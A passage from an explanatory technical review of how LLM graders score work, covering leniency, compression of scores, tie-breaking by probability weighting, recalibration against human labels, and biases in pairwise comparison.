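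The 33 configurations share models and prompts, so they are not 33 independent tests. Each response had only one rating, from a worker who self-reported their experience. Random errors in those ratings would not shift the average, but if workers are generally lenient, a grader that scores below them may be less harsh than it looks, or even accurate.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI graders with human raters on seven sets of work and found a similar tendency. The three language models and Jev, a commercial model that grades without explanations, gave lower average grades than the human raters on six of the seven sets. But Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same type as Jev, gave higher grades than the raters on three sets.

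The gap was largest on essays by learners of English. The human labels were in the top two of five levels for 36.3 per cent of the judgements, while Jev and the language models each put at most 4.2 per cent there. For each one-level rise in the human label, these graders' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level. Rao and Callison-Burch found a rise of 0.50 when they compared one human rater with another. This comparison understates the models' compression, because the human rater was compared with a single rater's score, which is noisier than the average of two used for the models. Jev still ranked the essays about as well as a single human rater did, so its problem was mainly how it used the scale.

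### Central tendency in clinical scoring

Clinicians sometimes screen for dementia by asking a patient to draw a clock and scoring the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave 597 of these drawings to several models, about 100 at each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet compressed their scores even more. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5's scores for clocks drawn by patients in Thailand.

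Any grader that makes mistakes will compress scores toward the middle to some extent, because an error on a drawing that deserves 0 can only be upward. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on scored clock drawings. GPT-5's rate of errors toward the middle was 34.0 per cent, against 25.6 per cent for the trained model. So GPT-5 compresses scores more than a grader trained for the task, but by less than its 34.0 per cent rate alone would suggest.

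The clock-drawing paper argues that GPT-5 can recognise extreme cases but avoids extreme scores. The figures for the best drawings don't fit this well. GPT-5 scored 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 as 5s, but only 22 of those that deserved a 5. A grader that was only reluctant to use extreme scores would still give more 5s to the better drawings. GPT-5 may be unable to tell good clocks from very good ones, and a different rating format would probably not fix that.

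### Why the direction changes

Compression can make the same grader look lenient in one study and harsh in another. When *b* is below 1, the grader is usually accurate at one point on the scale, overrating work below it and underrating work above it. If GPT-5-mini's ratings of ICLR papers follow a straight line, that point is about 7. Most of the papers were weaker than that, so the model's average rating was too high. If the conference had received only excellent papers, the same model would have looked slightly harsh.

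But graders also differ in how generously they score identical work. The quality of the work can't explain the gap between the essay graders, or why only the Qwen3 scores clustered near 10 in mathematics.

Compression appears in peer review, clock drawings, the English learners' essays, two of the four sets of English school essays and some of the mathematics and workplace graders. It is more widespread than either leniency or severity, but the long narratives show that developers can't assume it will occur.

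### Possible causes

In the essay and workplace audits, most AI graders scored below people. This suggests that training chatbots on human approval, a common explanation for lenient graders because it teaches them to please, is not the main influence on their scores. Scores also rise with some new versions of a model and fall with others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the Brazilian essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 did, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

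Instructions can also affect scores a great deal. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to be a tough evaluator, it gave an 8 to 7 per cent of papers, compared with 50 per cent under their usual instructions. This removed most of the leniency, lowering the average to about 5.8, close to the human average for the full sample. But it made the compression worse, with 73 per cent of papers now getting a 6.

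Training might still explain the leniency of particular models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could also compress scores, if annotators avoid extreme scores and models learn to do the same. Both ideas are conjecture, because none of these studies compared a model before and after such training. Zhang and colleagues did test whether medical language in the prompt made the models cautious. Removing it did not help, and the share of the best drawings that GPT-5 recognised fell from 22 per cent to 5 per cent.

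Another possibility is that graders bunch their scores because they have nothing to compare the work with, and the evidence partly supports this. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored example drawings raised its accuracy on the best clocks from 22 to 52 per cent, but on the worst only from 35 to 41 per cent. In the peer review study, GPT-5-mini normally saw one reference paper for each possible rating. Removing these references cut the share of papers it scored 5 or lower from 18 to 3 per cent. Even with the references, its average score was 1.16 points too high.

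Graders that see one response at a time aren't always lenient, either. The three commercial models that judged workplace responses this way were among the harshest graders in that audit. One fine-tuned model's scores did fall from 1.21 points above the workers' to 0.65 below when it saw several responses together, but Lyu and Thompson had also added worked examples and simplified the form, so any of the three changes could be the cause.

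Weak work may also get high scores because it looks good until someone finds the flaw. This fits the mathematics results, where the gap between the scores of correct and wrong solutions shrank as the problems became harder for the grader to solve. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above average and their own method had scored below average. Eighty of them skipped steps that a reader would need in order to check the solution. But nobody varied how visible the flaws were while keeping everything else the same, so this too is conjecture. It also can't explain why models were too harsh on essays.

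Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the models were so severe because human raters follow conventions that the written instructions leave out. The people who marked the English learners' essays had been trained on work by such students, while the models had only the written levels, the highest of which was "native-like facility". The models were much too harsh on grammar, where the levels used vague terms such as "some errors". They came closer to the raters on cohesion, where the levels named features that a reader can look for, such as transitional words. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this explanation experimentally, and they say their data can't rule out other causes, such as a shared reluctance to give top grades. They propose giving the models sample essays for each level and rewriting the grammar scale to name observable features.

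## Correcting scores without leaving the absolute scale

A developer who needs a pass mark has good reason to keep absolute scores, because comparisons don't show whether any answer is good enough. Changing how a grader produces its scores can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Adjusting the scores afterward can move them to a better place on the scale, but it can't break ties.

### How often scores tie

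In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 model graders score 5,000 pairs of responses, one response at a time. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs and at least as high in 92.6 per cent, so it tied the two responses in 42.5 per cent. A developer using these scores to pick the better response would have to choose at random in the tied pairs.

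An obvious remedy is a longer scale, and Girrbach and colleagues also tried ten points.

| Grader | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Llama's ties fell by 15.4 percentage points, with 11.1 going to the preferred response and 4.3 to the other. InternLM's ties halved, but the extra decisions were right no more often than wrong. The longer scale helped Llama, which could tell the responses apart, but added noise to InternLM's scores. The test may understate the benefit of a ten-point scale, because the published prompt describes ten levels but its instructions still call for a whole number between 1 and 5.

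The graders scored every response ten times. Even the most consistent graders gave their most common score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, so a single score leaves out part of a grader's judgement.

### Weighting each score by its probability

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. If the prompt asks for a score and nothing else, these probabilities show how close the grader came to giving a different score. A developer can turn them into a probability-weighted score:

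1. Read the model's probability for each number on the scale.
2. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, because the model may have given some probability to other words.
3. Multiply each number by its probability and add the results.

Suppose a grader produces these probabilities for two answers.

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Printed score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
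| Answer A | 10% | 25% | 60% | 5% | 0% | 8 | 7.6 |
| Answer B | 0% | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 8 | 8.3 |

For answer A, the sum is 6 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.60 + 9 × 0.05 = 7.6. Both answers receive a printed score of 8 because that is the most probable number for each, but the grader gave 7 a higher probability than 9 for A and a lower one for B.

Weighting mostly undoes the rounding and barely changes *a* and *b*. A grader that splits its probability between 8 and 9 for mediocre work is still lenient after weighting. But switching to weighted scores can change which answers pass. With a pass mark of 8, answer A passes on its printed score but fails on its weighted score.

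Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, calculated both kinds of score from the same probabilities, so differences between prompts can't explain their results. Weighting was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, some of which involved graders that were given two responses together. When graders scored one response at a time without writing an explanation, weighting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a large set of response pairs from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent. These figures count a tie as half right.

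Nearly all of the gain from weighting came from ties. GPT-4o's printed scores tied in 17 per cent of pairs on a nine-point scale, and its weighted scores picked the right response in 72 per cent of those. The two methods were about equally accurate on the other pairs. Lengthening the scale to 99 points instead of weighting the scores made ties slightly more common, at 20 per cent of pairs, and lowered the printed scores' accuracy to 81.7 per cent.

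Weighting works less well if the grader explains its score first, because the explanation leads it to put most of the probability on one number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of Llama's weighted scores from 72.7 to 79.3 per cent. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only brief explanations, on GPT-4o and three small models, so newer models that reason at length may behave differently.

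### Combining a finer scale with weighting

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, asked graders for scores from 1 to 100, weighted the scores by probability and converted the results back to the original scale. They then counted how often a grader's single scores conflicted with its pairwise choices. With Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts fell from 23.32 to 14.89 per cent of pairs. Weighting alone reduced them to 17.08 per cent, and the longer scale alone reduced them to 17.94 per cent.

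Part of this improvement comes from counting tied scores as a conflict whenever the pairwise choice has a winner. Breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. The method also did little to bring scores closer to the human-checked reference scores. On the five-point scale, Llama's new score was nearer to the reference than its old one in only 51.77 per cent of cases.

The published conversion also makes scores too low. It multiplies the 100-point score by 4/99, which turns a perfect 100 into 4.04 instead of 5. Answers keep their order, but none could reach a pass mark of 4.5. The correct conversion is 1 + (score − 1) × 4/99.

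### The probability of "yes", and probes

A developer can ask the model whether a response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score, instead of asking for a number. Another method uses a probe, a small classifier trained on responses labelled good or bad. Its input is not the model's answer but its internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, taken just before it gives its verdict. Girrbach and colleagues compared these methods on ten sets of response pairs, breaking ties between printed scores at random.

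| Grader | Printed score, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 80% | not tested |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighting improved three of these graders by 4 to 6 points but made both Qwen3 models much worse. When Qwen3 14B scored 22 responses to each prompt, its weighted scores correlated at −0.15 with a ranking by GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.40 for its printed scores. Prometheus, a model trained to grade, failed because it didn't follow the new prompts, though a probe still recovered useful information from it. A developer therefore needs some labelled pairs to find out whether a model's probabilities are informative.

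The gains in the table may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. For printed scores, the graders first wrote detailed feedback, while for weighted scores they were prompted to act as strict evaluators and give only a number.

Weighted scores also had almost no advantage over printed scores in correlation with existing ratings. For Llama, the average correlation was 0.60 for weighted scores and 0.61 for printed scores. The probability of "yes" did worse, at 0.53, because it is usually close to 0 or 1, which separates good responses from bad ones but loses most of the differences within each group.

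### Changing the numbers on the scale

No range of scores suits every grader. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried scales ending at 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100 on 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each scale was the best for at least one combination. Choosing the scale with a separate set of labelled items gave better results than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

The starting number of a rating scale can affect how well an LLM grader's scores match human ratings, even though it should make no difference to the order of the scores. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had graders rate the coherence of news summaries on four five-point scales starting at 0, 1, 2 or 3. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models mostly answered 4 and the smaller Qwen models mostly answered 2. Across the four scales, the correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's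 scores and human ratings ranged from 0.257 to 0.426.

The formula for leniency shows what such a habit does. If a grader gives a favourite number m a share w of the weight in every score, then

score = w × m + (1 − w) × quality + noise

When a grader gives weight *w* to the number *m*, the slope *b* falls to 1 − *w* and *a* becomes *w* × *m*. For example, if a grader gives half the weight to the number 4, *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 2.

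Contrastive decoding tries to remove the habit with the help of a smaller model from the same family. The small model is a poor judge of summaries but tends to favour the same number. The method scores each number as

log(main model's probability) − λ × log(small model's probability)

and picks the highest. Suppose the main model gives 4 a probability of 50 per cent and 5 a probability of 40 per cent, while the small model gives them 60 and 20 per cent. With λ at 0.5, the main model's 50 per cent is divided by the square root of 0.6, which gives 0.65, and its 40 per cent by the square root of 0.2, which gives 0.89. The grader now answers 5, because the small model's strong preference for 4 suggests that habit explains much of the main model's preference too.

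| Grader | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 | 0.344 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, corrected | 0.363 | 0.390 | 0.337 | 0.408 | 0.375 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 | 0.392 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, corrected | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.426 | 0.398 | 0.438 |

The correction helped most on the scales where the graders had done badly, and slightly hurt Llama on the two where it had done well. When Fujinuma used a larger helper model, at 7B, to correct the 14B one, the correlation on the 1–5 scale fell to 0.282, because the helper shared too many of the main model's correct judgements and the method subtracted those as well.

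### Worked examples and official answers

Showing the grader a scored answer gives it something to compare the work with. While testing a financial advice assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) noticed that a single example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses. So in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they gave five model graders a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 5.

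References labelled 1 to 4 pulled the scores of three of the graders toward the label. A full-mark reference did not have this effect, and it gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human scores. It also changed 46 per cent of GPT-4o's scores on one dataset. However, the full-mark references came with the datasets, while AI models wrote the others on request, so the quality of the references may explain part of the difference.

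Smaller changes to the prompt can also change individual scores without making the ranking worse. When Li and colleagues listed the levels of the rubric (the written scoring guide) from 5 down to 1, 24 per cent of GPT-4o's scores on that dataset changed, but the overall correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. A developer who changes a prompt's layout should therefore check the pass mark again, even if the ranking looks as good as before.

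Some rubrics award points for separate criteria. The grader picks the level the answer reaches on each criterion and adds up the points instead of choosing an overall number. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested such rubrics on questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The graders were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. With the full rubrics, all six versions gave average marks within 0.012 of the group's average, where 1 is full marks.

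Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer raised marks by only 0.016 and left reliability about the same (0.880 before, 0.888 after). Reliability here means the share of variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers. Removing both raised marks by 0.074, lowered reliability to 0.628, and shrank the typical spread between answers to 68 per cent of its original size. In the formula, *a* went up and *b* went down.

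The official answer mattered most when the grader couldn't solve the problem alone. Without it, scores on a mathematics question kept their full spread, while scores on questions that a grader could check only against the official answer lost about two-thirds of theirs. This fits Son and colleagues' finding that graders are worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones on harder problems.

No human marked these answers, so the increase of 0.074 is relative to the marks under the full rubric, which may be too high or too low. The rubrics also had no visible benefit for essays, which had no official answers. Six AI-written essays on the same question got average marks within 0.04 of each other even under a rubric with 26 levels. They may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart.

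### Subtracting a grader's severity

Once the grading is finished, the simplest correction is to estimate each grader's leniency, *a*, and subtract it from that grader's scores. If all the graders score one shared batch, a grader's average on that batch minus the group's average estimates *a*, but subtracting this estimate doesn't remove any leniency they all share.

Subtracting a grader's leniency can improve the order when different graders have scored different answers. In the earlier example, the lenient grader gave the weaker answer a 7, and the accurate grader gave the better answer a 6. Subtracting the lenient grader's 2 extra points lowers the 7 to a 5, which puts the answers in the right order.

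Subtracting the same amount from all of one grader's scores can't change their order. Neither can any other correction that depends only on the score and always turns a higher score into a higher corrected score. Equal scores stay equal, and a higher score stays higher even if it went to the worse answer. The rank correlation with human scores and the choice of the best answer therefore stay the same.

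Leniency also cannot be corrected once it has pushed scores against the top of the scale. With an *a* of 4, the four example scores became 7, 9, 10 and 10, so the best answer tied with a weaker one, and subtracting 4 does not break the tie.

### Refitting scores to human labels

If the grader also compresses its scores, subtracting a single number can't correct them all. Refitting estimates both *a* and *b*. People score a sample of the answers, and the developer fits a line that predicts their scores from the grader's, as Morandi does.

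The table shows three attempts to correct the compressing grader from the first section. The pass mark is 7, and the human labels match what the answers deserve.

| Correction | Deserves 3 | Deserves 5 | Deserves 6 | Deserves 8 | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Subtract the average error of 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Refit the printed scores | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
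| Refit the scores before rounding | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

Subtraction corrects the average but gives the one good answer a failing score. Refitting the printed scores gives the line 3 × score − 17, which spreads them out but still gives both 8s the same corrected score. Only the last row is right. It uses the line 5 × score − 32, which requires the unrounded scores of 7.0, 7.4, 7.6 and 8.0. Probability weighting might recover these.

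Real scores contain noise, and a steep line magnifies it. With a slope of 5, a random error of 0.2 becomes a full point. A line fitted by least squares is flatter when the scores are noisy, so it magnifies the noise less. But the corrected scores are then too low for the best answers and too high for the worst, so a high pass mark would reject some good work.

Estimating the average error takes few labels. If the gap between grader and human typically varies by 1.5 points from one answer to the next, 100 randomly chosen answers are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.3 points. Estimating *b* is harder and requires labelled answers from both ends of the quality range. The labels must also come from the same kind of work as the answers being scored. The refitted scores will be as lenient as the people who supplied the labels.

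Developers can correct a pass rate in the same way, by inverting Lee and colleagues' formula. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which answers passed wrongly. Developers can also keep the scores as they are and move the pass mark, for instance so that a known share of the work fails.

Liu and colleagues combined six small graders using a network trained on human scores. Their results show that such a correction can improve the scores' placement on the scale much more than their order. Among responses with similar predictions, the average gap between predicted and human scores was 0.059 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.179 to 0.221 for single graders and simpler combinations. But rank correlation rose by only 0.042 over the best single grader (95 per cent confidence interval −0.007 to 0.088).

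Training can also change the grader itself. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to match the whole spread of human ratings. If five people rate a summary 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the model learns to give a 3 a probability of 20 per cent, a 4 60 per cent and a 5 20 per cent. Ordinary training would teach it only the 4. This training on the whole spread can break ties between items and change their order, because the model learns from each item's text as well as its score.

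### What each repair needs

| Repair | What it needs | Effect on *a* and *b* | Can it break one grader's ties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer scale | A new prompt | Hard to predict | Yes, sometimes at random |
| Weighted score | Access to probabilities | Little | Yes |
| Probability of "yes" | Access to probabilities | Replaces the scale, so both need estimating again | Yes |
| Probe | Access to activations, and labelled responses | Replaces the scale, so both need estimating again | Yes |
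| Contrastive decoding | Probabilities from two related models, and some labels | Weakens the pull of a favourite number on both | Yes |
| Official answer | A correct answer for each question | Lowered *a* and raised *b* in Lin's test | Yes |
| Subtracting severity | A batch that all graders score, and a stable grader | Removes differences in *a* | No |
| Refitting | Human labels and a stable grader | Corrects both | No |

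Access to probabilities is often limited. Chen and colleagues used only the five most probable options because OpenAI's interface restricted how many it returned. Five options are enough for a five-point scale but could miss much of the spread on a 100-point one. When Liu and colleagues gave their network only the printed scores, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.263. Adding the weighted scores raised it to 0.367, and adding further details of the probabilities raised it only to 0.378.

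A developer without access can approximate a weighted score by asking for the score repeatedly and averaging the results. For answers A and B above, averaging ten scores for each would put them in the right order about 99 per cent of the time, but would cost ten times as much.

Subtraction and refitting also depend on the grader staying the same. Providers replace their models often, and in the essay audit one new version of Claude Sonnet scored the same essays 133 points lower than the previous version. A correction estimated on the old version would have made the new one's scores wrong by about that much. Developers can guard against this by keeping the labelled batch and having each new version score it before they reuse the correction.

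## Pairwise comparison and the errors it brings

Pairwise comparison removes a grader's general leniency without anyone having to measure it. But a grader can be lenient toward a feature that only one answer has, such as a confident tone. Comparison doesn't remove that kind of leniency and can make it worse.

### The Bradley–Terry model and why leniency cancels

The usual formula for turning pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a strength, s, and predicts

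chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where e is about 2.718. Two items of equal strength each win half the time. An item that is stronger by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time.

The score formula from the first section leads to this model. The leniency, *a*, cancels because it is in both inner scores, so the choice depends only on *b* times the difference in quality, plus noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that if the noise in each score follows a Gumbel distribution, the chance of winning takes exactly the Bradley–Terry form. An answer's strength is then *b* times its quality, in units that depend on the amount of noise.

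The slope, *b*, does not cancel. The table shows how often the better answer wins under the accurate grader and the compressing grader from the first section, assuming both have the same noise.

| Difference in quality | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 55% |
| 2 points | 88% | 60% |
| 5 points | 99% | 73% |

With a difference of one point, the compressing grader does little better than chance. Even if every error were independent, a majority vote would need about 10 comparisons from the accurate grader, or about 270 from the compressing grader, to be right 95 per cent of the time.

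Comparison helps more when the grader can detect a difference that its scores don't show. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored 7,000 pairs of responses from 0 to 100 and also compared them directly. The scores tied in 59.8 per cent of pairs, but the direct verdicts tied in only 3.9 per cent. In the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, GPT-5's direct verdict was right 78.5 per cent of the time, so most of those ties hid a difference the model could detect. Not every task benefits this way. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes the advantage of comparison in reviewing papers to better placement rather than better ordering.

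Leniency can also cancel out when a developer compares absolute scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that model graders' scores shift with the language of the answer. But when both answers were in the same language, a Qwen grader scored the better chat answer at least as high as the worse one in 93.0 per cent of English pairs, 91.0 per cent of Russian pairs and 93.6 per cent of Italian pairs. Some reward models varied more between languages, by up to 8 points. In *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that such stable accuracy can mislead developers, because a fixed pass mark would still accept very different shares of answers in different languages.

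### Fitting strengths to comparisons

Suppose a grader compares three answers, judging each pair 15 times, and the better answer wins 11 times out of 15 in every pair.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| B | 4 | – | 11 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 4 | – | 8 |

The best-fitting strengths are the ones that predict the right total for every answer. The calculation is easier with u = e^s, because the chance that A beats B is then u_A / (u_A + u_B). Values of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C predict these totals:

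- A: 15 × 4/6 + 15 × 4/5 = 10 + 12 = 22
- B: 15 × 2/6 + 15 × 2/3 = 5 + 10 = 15
- C: 15 × 1/5 + 15 × 1/3 = 3 + 5 = 8

All three match. Taking natural logarithms gives strengths of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The fit is not perfect, because the model predicts that A will beat C 12 times and B 10 times, but A beat each of them 11 times.

An answer that wins every comparison has no finite strength estimate, because a higher value always fits the results better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* by counting the grader's probabilities as partial wins. If the grader gives A an 80 per cent probability of being better than B, A gets 0.8 of a win and B gets 0.2.

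### Two bad answers still produce a winner

Adding 5 to every strength leaves the differences the same, so it changes none of the predictions. For a grader with *b* = 1, the strengths above fit answers that deserve 8, 7.3 and 6.6 just as well as answers that deserve 3, 2.3 and 1.6. More comparisons within the batch would not show which set is correct.

A pass mark therefore needs an outside anchor, such as an answer that experts have judged to be just good enough. The developer adds the anchor to the batch and passes every answer judged better than it. If A ranked above B and B above C, using B as the anchor would pass A and fail C. But if the experts were too lenient about the anchor, the pass mark would be too low for every answer.

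Leaderboards often convert strengths to Elo points, a unit from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. *Before the Action* (2026) reports that AI models' ratings within a field spread over 345 to 490 Elo points, while their average scores on a five-point scale differed by less than one point. The paper describes this as compression by a factor of 430 to 725, but the two units aren't comparable. A spread of 345 to 490 Elo points means the best model would beat the worst in about 88 to 94 per cent of comparisons, but it doesn't show whether either model is good. The scores themselves are better evidence of bunching, since 95 to 98 per cent of those in scientific fields were 4 or higher.

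### Leniency toward a feature

Some graders are lenient only toward answers with a certain feature. The formula then needs another term:

score = a + b × quality + c × feature + noise

The feature is coded as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the number of extra points the feature earns. If both answers in a pair have the feature, c cancels like *a*, but it remains if only one does.

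Suppose a grader adds 1.5 points for a confident tone and compares a plain answer that deserves 6 with a confident one that deserves 5. With *b* = 1, the confident answer ends up half a point ahead, and the grader picks it 62 per cent of the time. With *b* = 0.2, quality counts for less but tone counts for as much as before, so the grader picks the worse answer 79 per cent of the time.

The same 1.5 points would raise the confident answer's absolute score, so in this formula neither format is better protected against irrelevant features. Any difference between them must come from rounding, or from the grader paying attention to different things when it sees two answers together.

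### The distractor experiments

Tripathi and colleagues tested this with three irrelevant features, which they call distractors: an assertive tone, wordy and complex language, and flattery. The graders were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. They scored single answers from 1 to 7 and judged pairs in both orders, with ties allowed.

In one experiment, each grader judged pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answer, adding one distractor without changing any facts or correcting any errors. The table shows how often the grader preferred the rewritten answer.

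| Distractor | Absolute scores | Pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy language | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattery | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger graders were not consistently better. Averaged over the distractors, pairwise verdicts flipped in 37.8 per cent of cases for the 70B Llama model and 32.8 per cent for the 3B one. The study had no neutral rewrite for comparison, so rewording alone may have caused some of the flips. Rewording is less likely to explain the gap between the formats, because both formats used the same rewrites.

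For another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that software could check, such as using certain keywords. They paired answers that followed every rule with versions that also contained a distractor, and told the graders to judge only the formatting. The right verdict was always a tie. Absolute scores usually gave a tie, but pairwise verdicts seldom did (see the first section).

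Developers could use this weakness to climb a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking. The ranking based on absolute scores changed less.

People may judge answers differently when rating them than when comparing them in pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* found that human annotators rated denser answers higher but favoured accuracy when comparing answers.

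### Do absolute scores resist distractors or just not move?

A grader that gave every answer a 6 would do perfectly in both experiments, since its scores would never flip and would always tie. Absolute scores could therefore be steady partly because they are compressed. If a grader internally scores two equally good answers at 7.0 and 7.3, it prints a 7 for both, but its pairwise choice can still follow the difference of 0.3.

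Tripathi and colleagues also varied the quality of the answers. They had the two large models grade an answer that followed all three rules and one that broke one, two or three of them. Without the assertive tone, the models usually identified the better answer in both formats. When only the worse answer was assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of absolute scores hardly changed. The absolute scores therefore did reflect quality. However, formatting rules are easy to check, and a grader might notice a broken rule but miss a weak argument.

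Probability-weighted scores provide another test because they are not rounded. Compression alone can't change the order of unrounded scores, since it shrinks the effects of quality and tone equally. Tripathi and colleagues say they weighted each score by its probability. But so many exact ties would be almost impossible without rounding, so the tie rates probably come from whole-number scores.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) also used weighted scores on 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instructions and the other only looks better. The last column of the table shows a remedy, in which the grader assesses each answer separately before comparing them.

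| Grader | Absolute | Pairwise | Pairwise after separate assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

Rounding can't explain why absolute scores did better here. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 explanations accurately described the weaknesses, so the graders had often identified the problem but still chose the wrong answer. Assessing answers separately takes an extra model call for each answer, though a developer can reuse the assessments in later comparisons.

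On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the pairwise format did better than absolute scoring, with GPT-4o reaching 69.4 per cent accuracy in the pairwise format and 52.3 per cent with absolute scores. But the absolute scores in that test were whole numbers, so ties may account for much of the gap.

In other cases, a coarse scale clearly hides a bias. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested models that judge recorded speech. When a second of silence was added to each end of the clips, one grader kept 86 per cent of its absolute scores the same, but the padded clips won only 6.9 per cent of direct comparisons with the originals, counting ties as half a win. Another grader gave louder clips exactly the same average score as the originals but favoured the louder clips in direct comparisons.

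Huo and colleagues also found biases that appeared only in absolute scores. Half a second of silence at each end raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by 0.59 points out of 10, but its comparisons were almost evenly split. Rounding therefore explains some of the apparent steadiness of absolute scores, but not the results with weighted scores or the fall in pairwise accuracy when the worse answer was assertive.

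In Jeong and colleagues' test, the gap between the formats was smallest for GPT-4o, the most accurate grader, but newer models still have strong biases in comparisons. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) paired 200 answers with versions that had the same content plus source labels and similar signs of evidence. GPT-5.5 chose the version with these additions 85.8 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 per cent. Extra length alone did not explain the effect. Zhao and colleagues tested only pairwise verdicts, so absolute scores might have shown the same bias.

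### Order effects

Swapping the order of two answers can also change the verdict. In the formula, the answer shown first gets an extra term, p, which is positive if the grader favours the first position and negative if it favours the second:

difference = b × (difference in quality) + p + noise

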